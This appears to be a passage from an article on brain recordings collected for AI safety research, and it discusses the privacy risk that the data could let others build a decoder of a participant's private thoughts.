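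The recordings that would be most useful for safety are also the most sensitive. Hundreds of hours of recordings from one person would help a model learn from that brain, but would also help someone else build a decoder for it. Mineault and colleagues hope to capture malice, deceit and moral judgement because people don't always reveal them through their behaviour. Participants may have good reasons to keep such thoughts private, and can't know in advance which ones a recording will contain.
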